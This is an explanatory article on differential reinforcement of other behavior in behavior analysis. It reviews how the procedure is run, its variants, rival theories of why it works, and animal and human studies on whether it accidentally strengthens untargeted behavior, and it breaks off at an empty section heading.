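# Differential reinforcement of other behavior and the risk of rewarding whatever else occurs

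## What DRO is and how it is carried out

Differential reinforcement of other behavior (DRO) is a procedure from behavior analysis for making an unwanted behavior less frequent. Behavior analysis is the branch of psychology that studies how the consequences of a behavior change how often it occurs. In DRO, a teacher or therapist picks one behavior to reduce, such as hitting, and gives the learner a reward each time a set period passes without it. Anything else the learner does in that period does not affect the reward. A standing warning about DRO is that the reward may come while the learner is doing something else unwanted, and may strengthen that behavior.

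Behavior analysts use the word *reinforcer* more narrowly than most people use *reward*. A reinforcer is an event that depends on a behavior and makes that behavior more frequent, so praise may be a reinforcer for one child but not for another. Researchers can check whether something is a reinforcer before they start a study. In *Parametric evaluation of procedural fidelity level with combined errors*, O'Neill, Rey and colleagues (2026) gave adult volunteers two buttons on a screen, one that earned a point at every click and one that earned nothing. They kept a volunteer's data only if the button that earned points was getting more clicks than the other by the last minute.

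The *target response* is the behavior that the teacher or researcher wants to reduce. *Extinction* means withholding the reinforcer that used to follow it, so the procedure depends on the reinforcer. If a boy hits because adults then give him attention, extinction means giving no attention for a hit. If he hits because adults then drop the task they had set him, extinction means keeping the task in front of him, because walking away would reinforce the hitting. Behavior analysts therefore try to find out what maintains a behavior before they treat it. DRO programs often put the target response on extinction as well as rewarding its absence, so if hitting declines, either part may have caused the decline.

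The usual alternative is differential reinforcement of alternative behavior, or DRA, in which the adult chooses one replacement response, such as raising a hand, and reinforces it. *Using Owner Return as a Reinforcer to Operantly Treat Separation-Related Problem Behavior*, a study of dogs, points out that DRO instead reinforces any behavior as long as the target response is absent.

### Running a session

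The strictest common form is the whole-interval resetting DRO, and a teacher who uses it begins by counting how often the behavior occurs. In an example from the IRIS Center's *Differential Reinforcement of Other Behavior* (2022), a guide for schoolteachers, the behavior occurs five times in 15 minutes, or once every three minutes on average, so the teacher sets a slightly shorter interval, say two and a half minutes. If the interval were much longer than the usual gap, the student would rarely get through one and would have little chance to learn that not hitting earns a reward. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier research in which intervals shorter than the average baseline gap worked better than longer ones. In their own experiment, that rule would have produced impractically short intervals, because people can click a button very fast. They instead used the gap between points, which was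 at least four seconds in the baseline, and set the DRO interval at two seconds.

Next the teacher starts a timer for two and a half minutes and watches. If the student hits, the teacher gives nothing and resets the timer. If the timer runs out with no hit, the teacher hands over the reinforcer and restarts the timer. A hit at two minutes twenty seconds therefore moves the earliest possible reward from two minutes thirty to four minutes fifty.

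Once the behavior has become rare, the teacher lengthens the interval or rewards only every other interval. Ellen Reese, a psychologist who taught behavior analysis at Mount Holyoke College, explained this to graduate students in a 1991 telephone seminar, published in *Ellen P. Reese* (Heward and Kimball, 2025). In her example, a class earns points for going five, ten or thirty minutes without disruption, and the teacher asks for longer stretches as the children learn self-control. Intervals in published studies vary widely. In *An Investigation into the Efficacy of Self-Monitoring*, children with autism could each earn a bite of food every 30 seconds for refraining from stereotypy, meaning repetitive movements or sounds. In *The Effects of a DRO and Self-Monitoring Program on Prisoners*, prisoners in an Italian jail earned a token for each full day without aggression, self-injury or damage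 to property.

DRO is harder to carry out than to explain. Someone has to watch continuously and give the reward when the target behavior has not occurred, which is easy to overlook in a busy room. This is why teachers use a timer, and why the IRIS Center suggests that a second adult watch while the teacher teaches.

### Variants

In a resetting DRO, the target response restarts the interval immediately. In a non-resetting DRO, the interval runs to its end, the learner gets no reinforcer for it, and a new interval begins. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarizes research, reproduces the abstract of a study that tried both procedures with a boy with autism. They reduced his stereotypy equally well and he preferred the resetting kind, but results from one boy are limited evidence.

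Intervals can be fixed, with the same length every time, or variable, with lengths that differ around an average so that the learner cannot predict when an interval will end.

Repp, Barton and Brulle (1983), in *A comparison of two procedures for programming the differential reinforcement*, compared whole-interval DRO, which requires that the target response be absent throughout the interval, with momentary DRO, which requires only that it be absent when the interval ends. The IRIS Center illustrates momentary DRO with a student who plays with the equipment in science lab. Her teacher looks up every five minutes and gives her a token if she is not playing with it at that moment, even if she was playing with it earlier in the interval. Lindberg, Iwata and colleagues (1999), in *DRO contingencies*, studied a variable-momentary schedule, in which the checks come at irregular times. Hammond,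 Iwata and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of Fixed Momentary DRO Schedules Under Signaled and Unsignaled Arrangements*, studied regular checks with and without a signal. Momentary DRO does not require the adult to watch constantly, but the adult misses whatever happens between checks.

### Two minutes of DRO

A hypothetical case illustrates the risk of rewarding whatever else occurs. A girl hits the children next to her about once every 12 seconds, and her teacher starts a 10-second whole-interval resetting DRO with tokens as the reinforcer. Over the next two minutes, the girl hits four times and earns ten tokens.

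| Token given at | Hits since the last token | What she was doing when it came |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | none | drawing |
| 20 s | none | waiting |
| 36 s | one, at 26 s | spitting |
| 46 s | none | drawing |
| 63 s | two, at 51 s and 53 s | waiting |
| 73 s | none | spitting |
| 83 s | none | drawing |
| 98 s | one, at 88 s | waiting |
| 108 s | none | spitting |
| 118 s | none | drawing |

The teacher was right to give every token, including the three she gave while the girl was spitting. Withholding any of those would have breached the procedure, because the rule covers only hitting. The girl earns tokens on the same terms whether she is drawing, spitting or sitting still.

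The choice of variant changes how many tokens she earns. If she had behaved the same way under a non-resetting rule, she would have earned nine tokens, because three of the twelve 10-second intervals contained a hit. Under a momentary rule with a check every 10 seconds, she would have earned all twelve, because none of her hits fell on a check. None of these rules takes spitting into account, whereas under DRA a teacher who gave tokens only for drawing would have given none for spitting.

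The IRIS Center gives teachers a similar warning, using the example of a boy who earns a reward for five minutes without interrupting, although he spent them shredding paper and throwing it on the floor. The risk is adventitious reinforcement, in which a response is strengthened because a reinforcer happened to follow it, even though the reinforcer did not depend on it. The table does not establish that this has happened to the girl. It records three times when a token coincided with spitting, but she may spit no more next week than she did last week. To find out, the teacher would need a count of spitting from before the tokens began. Reese advised the graduate students that, whichever reductive procedure a teacher uses, she should also look for good behavior and reinforce it.

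### What the names claim

Behavior analysts have never agreed on what those ten tokens reinforced, and the names they have given the procedure reflect their disagreement.

The psychologist G. S. Reynolds introduced the term DRO in 1961, in a paper on what he called behavioral contrast in pigeons that pecked a key for food. Killeen explains the effect in *A Theory of Behavioral Contrast*. Two schedules alternate, each with its own signal, and when food becomes scarcer in one, the bird responds faster in the other. A schedule that gives food for not pecking lets experimenters test whether the drop in food or the drop in pecking drives the effect, because pecking can fall while the food keeps coming. Later work pointed to the food. How often it comes in one schedule affects responding in the other, whatever behavior it controls in the first.

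Others described similar arrangements before and after Reynolds, under different names. ABA Technologies' essay *The Term DRO* traces the idea to B. F. Skinner, who wrote in 1938 of reinforcing "not responding". In a 1961 paper that reached the journal two months before Reynolds's, R. T. Kelleher used an identical procedure and called it differential reinforcement of pausing. In 1964 D. A. Grant called a similar procedure in classical conditioning "omission training", and Reese used the same term for the classroom version. Schoenfeld and Farmer wrote in 1970 of reinforcing "not R", where R is the response.

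Kelleher's and Skinner's terms suggest that the reinforcer acts on the gap between hits. On that view, the girl is learning to go longer without hitting, and it does not matter that she was drawing when she received one token and spitting when she received another. Reynolds's term suggests that the tokens strengthen something else she does, which then displaces hitting. In that case it matters a great deal which behavior they strengthen, so the worry about spitting follows much more naturally from his term than from the other two.

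An essay from ABA Technologies objects that the "other behavior" is hypothetical. Nobody specifies it and usually nobody measures it, yet people cite it as the reason the target response went away. They observe only that the target response is absent. The essay proposes the name "differential reinforcement of zero rate", which describes what the experimenter does, keeps nearly the same initials, and makes no guess about the result. The objection is fair, but it shows only that the label is not evidence of whether other behavior changes. Practical guides tend to mix the two readings. The IRIS Center tells teachers in one sentence that DRO rewards all behaviors except the undesired one, and in the next that it reinforces the absence of that behavior.

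### How researchers test it

Choosing between these readings requires measurement, and most of the measurements come from single-case designs, which compare the same person's behavior under different conditions. In *EBP Brief Packet*, a guide for people who work with autistic learners, Savage (2024) counts 58 such studies in support of the whole family of differential reinforcement procedures, including DRA. The samples are small, with three participants in the study by Lindberg and colleagues and three in the first experiment by Repp and colleagues.

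In a reversal design, the researcher measures the target response in a baseline phase, introduces the treatment, takes it away and brings it back. If responding changes in step with the treatment, coincidence is unlikely to be the explanation. O'Neill and colleagues used this design with a button-clicking task. For 90 seconds, a click could earn a point at most once every four seconds. The program then switched to DRO without announcement for three and a half minutes, and each two seconds without a click earned a point. The full plan had ten such rounds, two with correct DRO and eight with deliberate errors. Clicking fell in both correct rounds for 10 of the 11 people in the analysis. That figure slightly overstates the success rate, because the researchers had already excluded two volunteers whose clicking did not fall the first time. The phases were also so short that some ended while clicking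 was still changing.

In a multielement design, the researcher alternates the conditions quickly, session by session or even minute by minute, and looks for a lasting difference between them. This gives an answer sooner, but what a person learns in one condition can carry over into the next. Carryover can hide side effects, because spitting that the girl picked up under DRO might also occur in the comparison sessions, and the two conditions would then look alike. When taking a treatment away would be impractical or unkind, researchers can use a multiple-baseline design, which starts the treatment at different times for different people. The Italian prison study did this with four groups of four prisoners, and each group stayed in baseline until its turn came.

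Whichever design they choose, researchers learn only about the behavior they measure. O'Neill and colleagues put a single button on the screen to mimic ordinary DRO, in which the target response is often the only behavior recorded. They also left a Slinky, a spinning top, and pen and paper on the table so that the volunteers would have something to do while not clicking. When the clicking stopped, some volunteers may have picked up the Slinky and others may have sat and waited for points, but the study measured clicks per minute, which would be the same in both cases.

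## Why rewarding an absence might strengthen other behavior: theory and animal experiments

The volunteers in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment could have stopped clicking for several reasons. Points may have arrived while a volunteer was spinning the top, leading her to spin it more and click less. Clicking also no longer earned points, each click delayed the next point, and volunteers were getting points for doing something else. Researchers have offered each of these as an explanation of DRO. All of them explain why clicking fell, but they have different implications for what should happen to the spinning.

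### Rival accounts of DRO

Adventitious reinforcement is the explanation that best matches the procedure's name. A token arrives while the girl who hits her neighbors is drawing, and she draws more. This makes the next token more likely to arrive while she is drawing, and in time drawing replaces hitting. The process doesn't favor drawing over spitting. It strengthens whichever she happens to be doing when the early tokens arrive, so one child might end up drawing and another spitting.

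A simpler explanation is extinction, in which hitting falls because it no longer brings attention. If so, the teacher would do about as well by withholding attention and giving no tokens. In a thesis on rats, *Resurgence of Lever Pressing During a DRO Challenge*, Hudnall (2015) adds that responding can also fall when reinforcers keep coming but no longer depend on the response. In that case, giving tokens at set times, regardless of hitting, would reduce hitting about as well as DRO does.

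Under a resetting DRO, however, each hit also puts off the next token. That delay may act as a punisher, a consequence that makes the behavior it follows less frequent. Rieg, Smith and Vyse (1993), in *Differential Reinforcement of Other Behavior and Response Suppression*, trained rats to press a lever for food and then varied how long a press put off the next delivery. DRO suppressed pressing more when the delay was longer. The punishment account predicts this result, but the result is not decisive, because a longer delay also makes food less likely to follow a press closely and reinforce it by accident.

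The matching law, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein formulated, relates the way a learner divides behavior among options to the reinforcers that each option brings. With two options, it is

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the amounts of each behavior, in responses or in time, and R₁ and R₂ are the reinforcers each one brings. Let hitting be option 1 and everything else the girl does be option 2. Suppose that hitting brings her 30 reinforcers an hour and everything else brings 10. The law predicts that hitting will make up 30/40, or 75 percent, of her behavior. Now the teacher stops reacting to hits, but classmates still react five times an hour, and the prediction falls to 5/15, or 33 percent. If the teacher also gives 45 tokens an hour for not hitting, it falls to 5/60, or 8 percent. If she gives the 45 tokens by the clock instead, and five of them happen to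 come just after a hit, it is 10/60, or 17 percent.

Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, discuss this kind of reallocation as one reason why reinforcers given on a time-based schedule might reduce problem behavior. On this account, other behavior as a whole has to rise when hitting falls, because it is all that remains. The formula doesn't show which other behavior rises, because R₂ combines drawing, waiting and spitting. If each had its own term, we would still have to decide which tokens count toward which behavior.

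Other behavior could also increase even if the tokens did not strengthen it. When a response is no longer rewarded, people and animals usually begin to vary what they do (extinction-induced variability), and they often return to a response that was rewarded in the past (*resurgence*). A girl who starts spitting in the first days of DRO may be doing so because hitting no longer gets attention. In that case, she would also have started spitting if the teacher had withheld attention and given no tokens.

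To separate these accounts, researchers compare DRO with extinction and with a yoked time-based schedule. In the yoked condition, a second learner receives a reinforcer whenever a partner on DRO earns one, whatever the second learner is doing, so only the partner has to refrain from the target response.

| Account | DRO | Yoked time-based schedule | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventitious reinforcement | Target falls as another response displaces it. That response stays frequent. | Target may persist, because some reinforcers follow it by chance. Other responses may rise too. | Target falls. With no reinforcers, no other response gains a lasting advantage. |
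| Extinction of the target | Target falls. No particular other response rises. | Target falls about as fast as under DRO. | Target falls about as fast as under DRO. |
| Delay as a punisher | Target falls fastest. Other behavior fills the time. | Target falls more slowly, because a response costs nothing. | Target falls more slowly, for the same reason. |
| Matching law | Target falls furthest. Other behavior rises as a whole. | Target falls less far if some reinforcers coincide with it. | Target falls less far if something still reinforces it. |
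| Extinction-induced variability | Does not explain the target's fall. Various other responses rise for a while. | A similar or smaller rise. | The clearest rise, because all reinforcers have stopped. |

If the target response falls faster under DRO than under the yoked schedule, extinction cannot be the whole explanation. But adventitious reinforcement, punishment and matching are all consistent with that result, so we cannot distinguish among them by counting the target response. Only adventitious reinforcement predicts that some particular other response should become more frequent, stay frequent and keep occurring just before reinforcers arrive, and that this response should differ from one learner to the next.

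### Contiguity and contingency

Whether that prediction is plausible depends on what makes a reinforcer work. A reinforcer is contiguous with a response when the two occur close together in time, and contingent on it when the reinforcer is more likely given the response than without it. A reinforcer can be contiguous with a response many times without being contingent on it, as the girl's two minutes of DRO illustrate.

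Divide her 120 seconds into 60 slices of two seconds each. Ten slices contain a token, and she was spitting in three of those ten. Suppose that she spat in 18 slices altogether. Contingency strength is the probability of a token in a slice with the behavior, minus the probability in a slice without it. For spitting, that is

3/18 − 7/42 = 0.17 − 0.17 = 0

She spent 30 percent of her time spitting, and she received three of her tokens, also 30 percent, during that time. Spitting therefore did not make a token more likely.

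Suppose instead that she spat in only six slices and the same three tokens came during those slices. The result is 3/6 − 7/54, or about +0.37. Spitting now looks like a good way to get tokens, even though the teacher's rule has not changed. A chance result like this is more likely in two minutes with ten tokens than over a month with thousands.

For hitting, the contingency is 0/4 − 10/56, or −0.18, because none of the four slices with a hit contains a token. Not hitting therefore has a contingency of +0.18. This means DRO creates a positive contingency for other behavior as a whole, but not for any particular behavior within it. It can still slightly favor some behaviors. A behavior that fills long calm stretches will coincide with more than its share of tokens, and one that tends to follow a hit will coincide with less than its share, because no token comes in the ten seconds after a hit.

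The main disagreement about adventitious reinforcement is whether contiguity is enough to strengthen behavior or contingency is necessary. Suppose the early coincidences do make the girl spit more, so that she now spits in 36 of the 60 slices. If the tokens still arrive regardless of spitting, six of the ten will coincide with it, and the contingency is 6/36 − 4/24, which is still zero. If contiguity is enough, spitting should keep increasing, since it now coincides with twice as many tokens. If contingency is necessary, the increase should stop, since spitting still earns her nothing extra.

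Ingvarsson and Fernandez take the second view. They cite experiments in which reinforcers closely followed a response but were equally likely at other times. The response became less frequent, so contiguity was not enough to maintain it. These experiments do not rule out a short-lived effect, because a learner needs some experience to find out that a reinforcer is just as likely without the response.

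### Skinner's pigeons and later ones

The classic evidence for adventitious reinforcement is an experiment that B. F. Skinner published in 1948. He gave hungry pigeons five seconds' access to grain every 15 seconds, regardless of what they did. Nearly every bird settled into a routine. One turned counterclockwise, another tossed its head and a third hopped from side to side. Skinner called the routines superstitious. He argued that each bird happened to be making some movement when the food appeared, made it more often as a result, and was then more likely to be making it the next time food appeared.

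He also stopped the food for the hopping bird until it seldom hopped. When he started the food again, the bird began walking around the cage, and he reported that the hopping never came back. The same bird had acquired two different routines under the same schedule, so the form of the routine seemed to be a matter of chance.

Skinner relied mostly on watching the birds. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, the paper's only quantitative data is a running count of steps from a device resembling a tambourine. Without counts of the other movements, readers can't tell how often each one came just before food, or whether the birds differed as much as his descriptions suggest.

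Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with much closer measurement. An observer sorted all the pigeons' behavior into 16 categories, such as pecking the floor, flapping and turning in quarter circles, and pressed a button for each as it happened. Four birds received food regardless of their behavior, every 12 seconds in one condition and at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds in the other. Each bird had between 72 and 137 daily sessions of 64 food deliveries.

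The birds' behavior settled into two parts. Soon after eating, they did things such as turning, flapping or sidling along the wall, which varied from bird to bird. Staddon and Simmelhag called these *interim activities*. Later in the interval, each bird began a *terminal response*, which usually continued until food arrived. When food came every 12 seconds, the terminal response in all four birds was pecking at the wall that held the food hopper.

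Skinner's explanation fits neither part well. The behavior most often in progress when food came was the same in every bird, although accidental pairing should have produced different behavior in different birds. The behavior that did differ between birds rarely came just before food, so accidental pairing explains it poorly. One pigeon provides a more direct test. Under the irregular schedule, it spent the time before food with its head in the hopper opening for weeks. If contiguity with food were enough to maintain a behavior, this habit should have persisted. But when food began to come every 12 seconds, pecking became the terminal response, and the bird put its head in the hopper only earlier in the interval.

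In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) delivered food every 15 seconds, as Skinner had, and coded the birds' behavior every three seconds. In the first of nine experiments, all four pigeons behaved in almost the same way. They often circled away from the hopper after eating, then returned and moved along the hopper wall, bobbing their heads, stepping from side to side, bumping the wall with their breasts and scratching at it. This pattern appeared within the first two sessions. One bird also spent much of its time standing nearly still beside the hopper. None of the four pecked the wall, so the experiment did not reproduce Staddon and Simmelhag's result in detail.

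Timberlake and Lucas could recognize pieces of this common pattern in most of the movements Skinner had described. Every bird did some head-bobbing and some stepping, but an observer who noted only the most striking thing about each bird could easily have concluded that one had a head-bobbing routine and another a stepping routine.

Before the free food began, they also spent three days training two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, so that food would often coincide with those responses by chance. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, these pigeons still tended toward the usual wall-directed behavior, and so did pigeons in another experiment, which lost their food if they were near the hopper in the last three seconds of the interval. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the birds were showing parts of the way pigeons normally look for food. When they moved the hopper to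 the middle of the floor in a large chamber, the birds circled it, much as pigeons do when foraging on the ground.

Timberlake and Lucas found that consequences and earlier experience could change wall-directed behavior within limits. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that accidental pairings build arbitrary routines, but weaker evidence that such pairings don't adjust behavior the animal already has.

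### When withholding food does not stop a response

If a reward can produce behavior without reinforcing it, withholding the reward may not stop that behavior. This is a problem for DRO, which depends on the learner doing less of whatever makes it miss reinforcers.

In 1968 Brown and Jenkins introduced a procedure called autoshaping, in which they lit a key for several seconds before giving pigeons food. The birds began pecking the key, usually after fewer than 100 pairings of light and food, even though they did not need to peck to be fed. The next year Williams and Williams added an omission rule, under which a peck turned off the light and cancelled the food for that trial. Staddon and Simmelhag recount that the pigeons kept pecking.

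Williams and Williams's rule resembles DRO in rewarding only trials without the target response. But whenever a pigeon refrained from pecking, it saw the light followed by food again. That sequence had led pigeons to peck in the first place, so the rule kept renewing the pecking it penalized.

Rats behaved similarly in an experiment described in an abstract reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club. They had 60 one-minute trials in a session and received a sugar solution at the end of every trial in which they had not pressed a lever. The rats learned to press the lever anyway and kept pressing it, and they became more likely to press as the session went on. Animals with no previous training did the same.

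Rats that receive small amounts of food at regular times also drink far more water than they need. In a 1969 experiment, Segal and Oden gave rats food every 60 seconds but postponed it by 30 or 60 seconds when a rat licked the drinking tube. Every rat still developed excessive drinking. Moran and Rudolph later used delays of between 10 seconds and four minutes, and most of their rats drank much less than yoked partners that received the same food but whose licks did not delay it. An omission rule can therefore reduce this kind of behavior, but not reliably.

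A response may also change its form. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary of a 1981 experiment by Davey and colleagues, rats whose food was cancelled when they touched a lever touched it less often and switched from pawing it to nosing it. If the experimenters had defined the target as pawing, it would have seemed almost eliminated, and nosing would have looked like a new and unwanted "other behavior". The nosing would probably have been caused by the lever's connection with food, not by an accidental reward.

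### The case against adventitious reinforcement

Ingvarsson and Fernandez draw on this work to argue that adventitious reinforcement has little support as an explanation of behavior under time-based schedules. When experimenters trained pigeons to peck for food and then delivered it on a timer whether or not the birds pecked, pecking often fell nearly to zero. Pecks had regularly come just before food during training, so accidental pairings should have maintained at least some pecking. The decline occurred even when the experimenters kept the time between deliveries the same, at values from five seconds to four minutes.

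They put more weight on direct observations of pigeons, which behaved alike under the same schedule. In related experiments, ring-necked doves behaved much as the pigeons had, whereas chickens under the same schedules spent nearly all their time scratching and pecking at the floor, as their wild relatives do when feeding. Species was a better predictor of a bird's behavior than what the bird had happened to be doing when food arrived.

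Their preferred explanation is *induction*, an idea they take from the psychologist William Baum. Events that matter for survival, such as food or pain, bring on behavior that evolution or past experience has tied to them. Food brings on searching and approaching in a hungry animal, which leaves less time for anything else. Induction could explain why free food reduces a problem behavior that never had to do with food. It could also explain why the reduction is often immediate, whereas accidental pairings would take time to build up another response.

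The argument is persuasive about Skinner's pigeons but less complete as a defense of DRO, because most of the evidence comes from time-based schedules. Under those schedules, some reinforcers will follow the target response, which may maintain it and leave less time for other behavior. A resetting DRO prevents this by withholding reinforcement for a full interval after each target response. Every reinforcer therefore follows some other behavior, which makes accidental strengthening of other behavior more likely.

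Ingvarsson and Fernandez acknowledge that studies of people under these schedules recorded only a few chosen responses, and that nobody knows what happened to the rest. The best measurements they cite, from experiments with college students, cover one alternative response that the experimenters provided. So the finding that adventitious reinforcement is rare holds for the responses that researchers chose in advance, which are not usually the ones textbooks warn about.

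Staddon and Simmelhag tried to record everything their pigeons did, so the pigeon studies do not have that gap. But a hungry pigeon in a bare box is concerned mainly with food and has few ways to act on that concern. A child who earns stickers in a classroom has many more things to do, and stickers may not strongly induce any particular behavior, so chance could have more influence on what the child does. This is a conjecture, and researchers could test it only by recording many behaviors in a setting like a classroom.

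The practical worry would remain even if induction were the cause. Ingvarsson and Fernandez point out that if a child has mostly received attention for misbehaving, attention given on a timed schedule may bring on more misbehavior. A teacher who saw this would have the problem that the warning describes, but accidental reinforcement would not be the cause. If the reward is strengthening spitting by accident, she can add spitting to the list of behaviors that cost a token. If the reward itself brings on spitting, that rule may fail, as it did with Williams and Williams's pigeons, and she would do better to change the reward.

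### Rats and monkeys under DRO

Most early animal experiments on DRO tested how well it removes a response, and measured only that response. Uhl and Garcia compared omission training with extinction in rats in 1969, and later researchers cite their work as evidence that omission training may suppress a response more robustly than extinction does. Hudnall cites a 1971 experiment by Zeiler in which responding disappeared faster under DRO than under extinction. If DRO worked only through extinction, adding reinforcers should not have helped.

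However, the results can depend on the measure used. In another experiment, thirty rats learned to press a bar for water and then went through extinction, omission training or free water every 45 seconds. The experimenters counted presses, timed how long each rat took to go 15 minutes without pressing, and calculated the rate of pressing up to that point. They concluded that many findings about extinction depend on which of these measures a researcher reports. None of the three shows what the rats did instead of pressing.

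A 1976 experiment with squirrel monkeys compared DRO with extinction and with training in a specific alternative response, which is a form of DRA. In general, DRO reduced lever pressing more slowly than the alternative-response training did. A possible reason, based on the matching law, is that reinforcing one chosen response strengthens a single competitor to lever pressing, whereas DRO spreads reinforcers over everything else the monkey does. If DRO reliably created a strong competitor by accident, it might have reduced lever pressing faster. The comparison covers only how fast lever pressing fell and does not show what the monkeys on DRO were doing instead.

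Davis and Bitterman (1971), in *Differential reinforcement of other behavior (DRO)*, ran the yoked comparison needed to test the rival accounts. They first trained rats to press a lever for food that became available every 30 seconds on average. One group then moved to a 10-second DRO, while the other received food at the same times whether or not they pressed. After extensive retraining, they alternated days of a 30-second DRO with days of the original schedule. The second group again received matching free food on the DRO days.

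Both times, pressing fell faster and further in the rats on DRO. Since the two groups received the same food at the same times, neither the amount of food nor its timing can explain the difference. Davis and Bitterman attributed most of it to adventitious reinforcement of lever pressing in the yoked rats, because some of the free food arrived just after a press and kept those rats pressing. This result is some evidence against the claim that accidental reinforcement hardly ever matters, though it concerns a response that the rats already made often and that food had reinforced for a long time. Punishment would also produce a difference in this direction, since a press delayed food only for the DRO rats.

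Davis and Bitterman also looked at what the DRO rats did instead of pressing. All of them developed the same distinctive habit of waiting at the food cup. This is weak evidence that the procedure accidentally reinforced "other behavior", because accidental reinforcement should have given different rats different habits, and a hungry rat that expects food has an obvious reason to wait where it arrives. Davis and Bitterman found no direct evidence that the waiting contributed to the fall in pressing, and it may have been a result of that fall instead.

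Hudnall came closer to testing the worry about unwanted behavior, using five rats and two levers. The rats first earned a food pellet for every 20 presses on the left lever. Next, neither lever produced food, and left pressing fell nearly to zero. The rats then earned pellets on the right lever on the same schedule. Finally, Hudnall put the right lever on a 15-second resetting DRO for at least 30 sessions, while presses on the left lever had no effect. Pressing the left lever thus stood in for an old bad habit that the DRO rule did not cover.

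DRO eliminated right pressing in all five rats, and left pressing returned in all of them. Three rats averaged between 40 and 60 left presses a minute during DRO, and the other two averaged about 25 and 12. Left pressing continued to some degree throughout the phase, which lasted 30 to 40 sessions. In the earlier experiments Hudnall reviews, old responses that returned during extinction usually faded in fewer than 12 sessions.

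The return of left pressing is easy to explain without adventitious reinforcement. Pressing the right lever no longer produced food, so the rats went back to the lever that used to produce it. Four of the five were also earning food at only half to two thirds of the previous rate, and a drop in food can also revive old behavior. The persistence of left pressing needs further explanation, and Hudnall suggests that pellets happened to follow left presses often enough to maintain them.

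The timing of the presses only partly supports that suggestion. If pellets reinforced whatever came just before them, left presses should have become concentrated at the end of the 15-second interval. But after 20 to 30 sessions, four of the rats pressed less as the next pellet approached. The fifth rat's presses stayed spread across the interval and often increased just before the pellet. Hudnall also reports that most of the rats pressed more in the final second before food in sessions when they pressed more overall. That is weak evidence, because a rat that presses more in total will usually press more in any given second.

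The experiment had no yoked group, in which rats would have received pellets at the same times but with no rule about the right lever, so it can't show whether the left pressing depended on DRO or only on regular food. Hudnall mentions an earlier experiment in which food at varying times, about every 30 seconds, produced no resurgence, but its procedure differed in too many other ways to settle the question. Her results do show that an old response outside the DRO rule can come back strongly and last for weeks while the target response disappears. If only the right lever had been recorded, DRO would have looked completely successful.

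## Laboratory experiments with people that measured the other behavior

Hudnall gave her rats a second lever and counted the presses on it, so she could measure behavior other than the response DRO was meant to reduce. A few researchers have done the same with people. They reward one response until it is frequent, then switch to DRO and keep counting that response and at least one other that doesn't affect the rewards. If the rewards accidentally strengthen other behavior, the count of the other response should go up.

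Behaviorist Book Club's *Differential reinforcement of other behavior increases untargeted behavior* summarizes an experiment that Jessel, Borrero and Becraft published under that title in 2015. They had 13 college students work at a computer and compared DRO with extinction and with rewards at fixed times. Their main result was that DRO increased untargeted behavior. In *"Other" behavior and the DRO*, Hangen, Romero and colleagues (2020) repeated the procedure with children and describe the earlier result more cautiously, as some evidence that DRO strengthens other behavior.

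The caution is reasonable, because a response can become more frequent without having been strengthened. A student with one mouse can click only one button at a time. Suppose she spends half of a session on the target button when rewards come on a timer, and a tenth of it under DRO. If she spends a third of her remaining time on the other button in both cases, that button takes up 17 percent of the session on the timer and 30 percent under DRO. Her use of it nearly doubles only because she spends less time on the target button.

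### Taking DRO apart

Researchers want to compare DRO with both extinction and time-based delivery because each removes a different part of DRO. Under extinction, the target no longer produces rewards, so the student has time for other behavior, but no rewards arrive that could strengthen it. If she uses the other button more under DRO than under extinction, the rewards probably contributed. On a time-based schedule, rewards keep coming whether or not she leaves the target alone. If she uses the other button more under DRO than on this schedule, the requirement to refrain probably contributed too.

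A fixed timer is a fair comparison only if it delivers about as many rewards as DRO does, at about the same times, which isn't guaranteed. Under DRO, rewards cluster in the periods when a student isn't clicking the target, and they may be scarce at the start, when she still is. A yoked schedule solves this by copying the timing of the rewards that someone earned under DRO.

Rey and colleagues used yoked schedules in two articles from 2020, both of which Ingvarsson and Fernandez discuss. University students saw two options on a computer, and one of them, the target, produced rewards on a variable-ratio schedule, in which the number of responses needed for each reward varies unpredictably around an average, as in a slot machine. The researchers then introduced DRO and compared it with a yoked variable-time schedule or with periods of extinction.

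In one of the articles, which replicated earlier work, the students made the fewest target responses and the most alternative responses under DRO. Rey and colleagues concluded that the results gave some general support to the idea that DRO accidentally reinforces other behavior.

Neither comparison fully rules out spare time as an explanation. The students made the fewest target responses under DRO, so they also had the most time for the alternative then. They had probably been busy with the target response beforehand, since faster responding earns more reinforcers on a variable-ratio schedule. Counting alternative responses per minute of time not spent on the target could test this explanation. If that rate were still highest under DRO, spare time could not be the reason.

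### When DRO went on for longer

The other article reports two experiments in which the students spent longer under DRO. They again made fewer target responses and more alternative responses than in the comparison conditions. The increase in alternative responses usually didn't last, but target responses stayed infrequent after it faded.

This is a serious problem for the explanation that DRO works through adventitious reinforcement. In that explanation, the target behavior stays low because another behavior has replaced it. If the replacement fades and the target doesn't return, something else must be keeping the target low. That could be a behavior nobody measured, such as tapping the desk, but it would have to take over just as the measured replacement faded, and in most of the students.

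Rey and colleagues concluded that DRO might accidentally reinforce other responses for a while, but that this could not entirely explain the fall in target responses. They thought the fall more likely depended on how easily a student could detect the DRO rule. On this view, a student stops clicking the target once she notices that rewards come when she leaves it alone. She may also try the other button, and if a reward arrives while she is using it, she will reasonably but mistakenly think that clicking it earns rewards. She will need more experience to learn that doing nothing works just as well.

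Clinical work gives this explanation some indirect support. *Rules and Statements of Reinforcer Loss in Differential Reinforcement of Other Behavior* (Iannaccone, Hagopian and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2013 study by Watts and colleagues as evidence that telling people the rule can make DRO more effective against severe problem behavior. We would expect this if much of the learner's task is to work out the rule, but also if people simply tend to follow instructions. A sharper test would count the other behavior as well. If the temporary rise comes from a search for the rule, it should shrink or disappear when the experimenter explains the rule at the outset.

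A temporary side effect may still be a nuisance for a teacher. We can't tell from the experiments how many school days would equal the students' longer exposure. A child who gets a token every ten minutes also has far fewer chances to learn that spitting makes no difference than a student in an experiment who gets rewards every few seconds.

### How often rewards followed the other response

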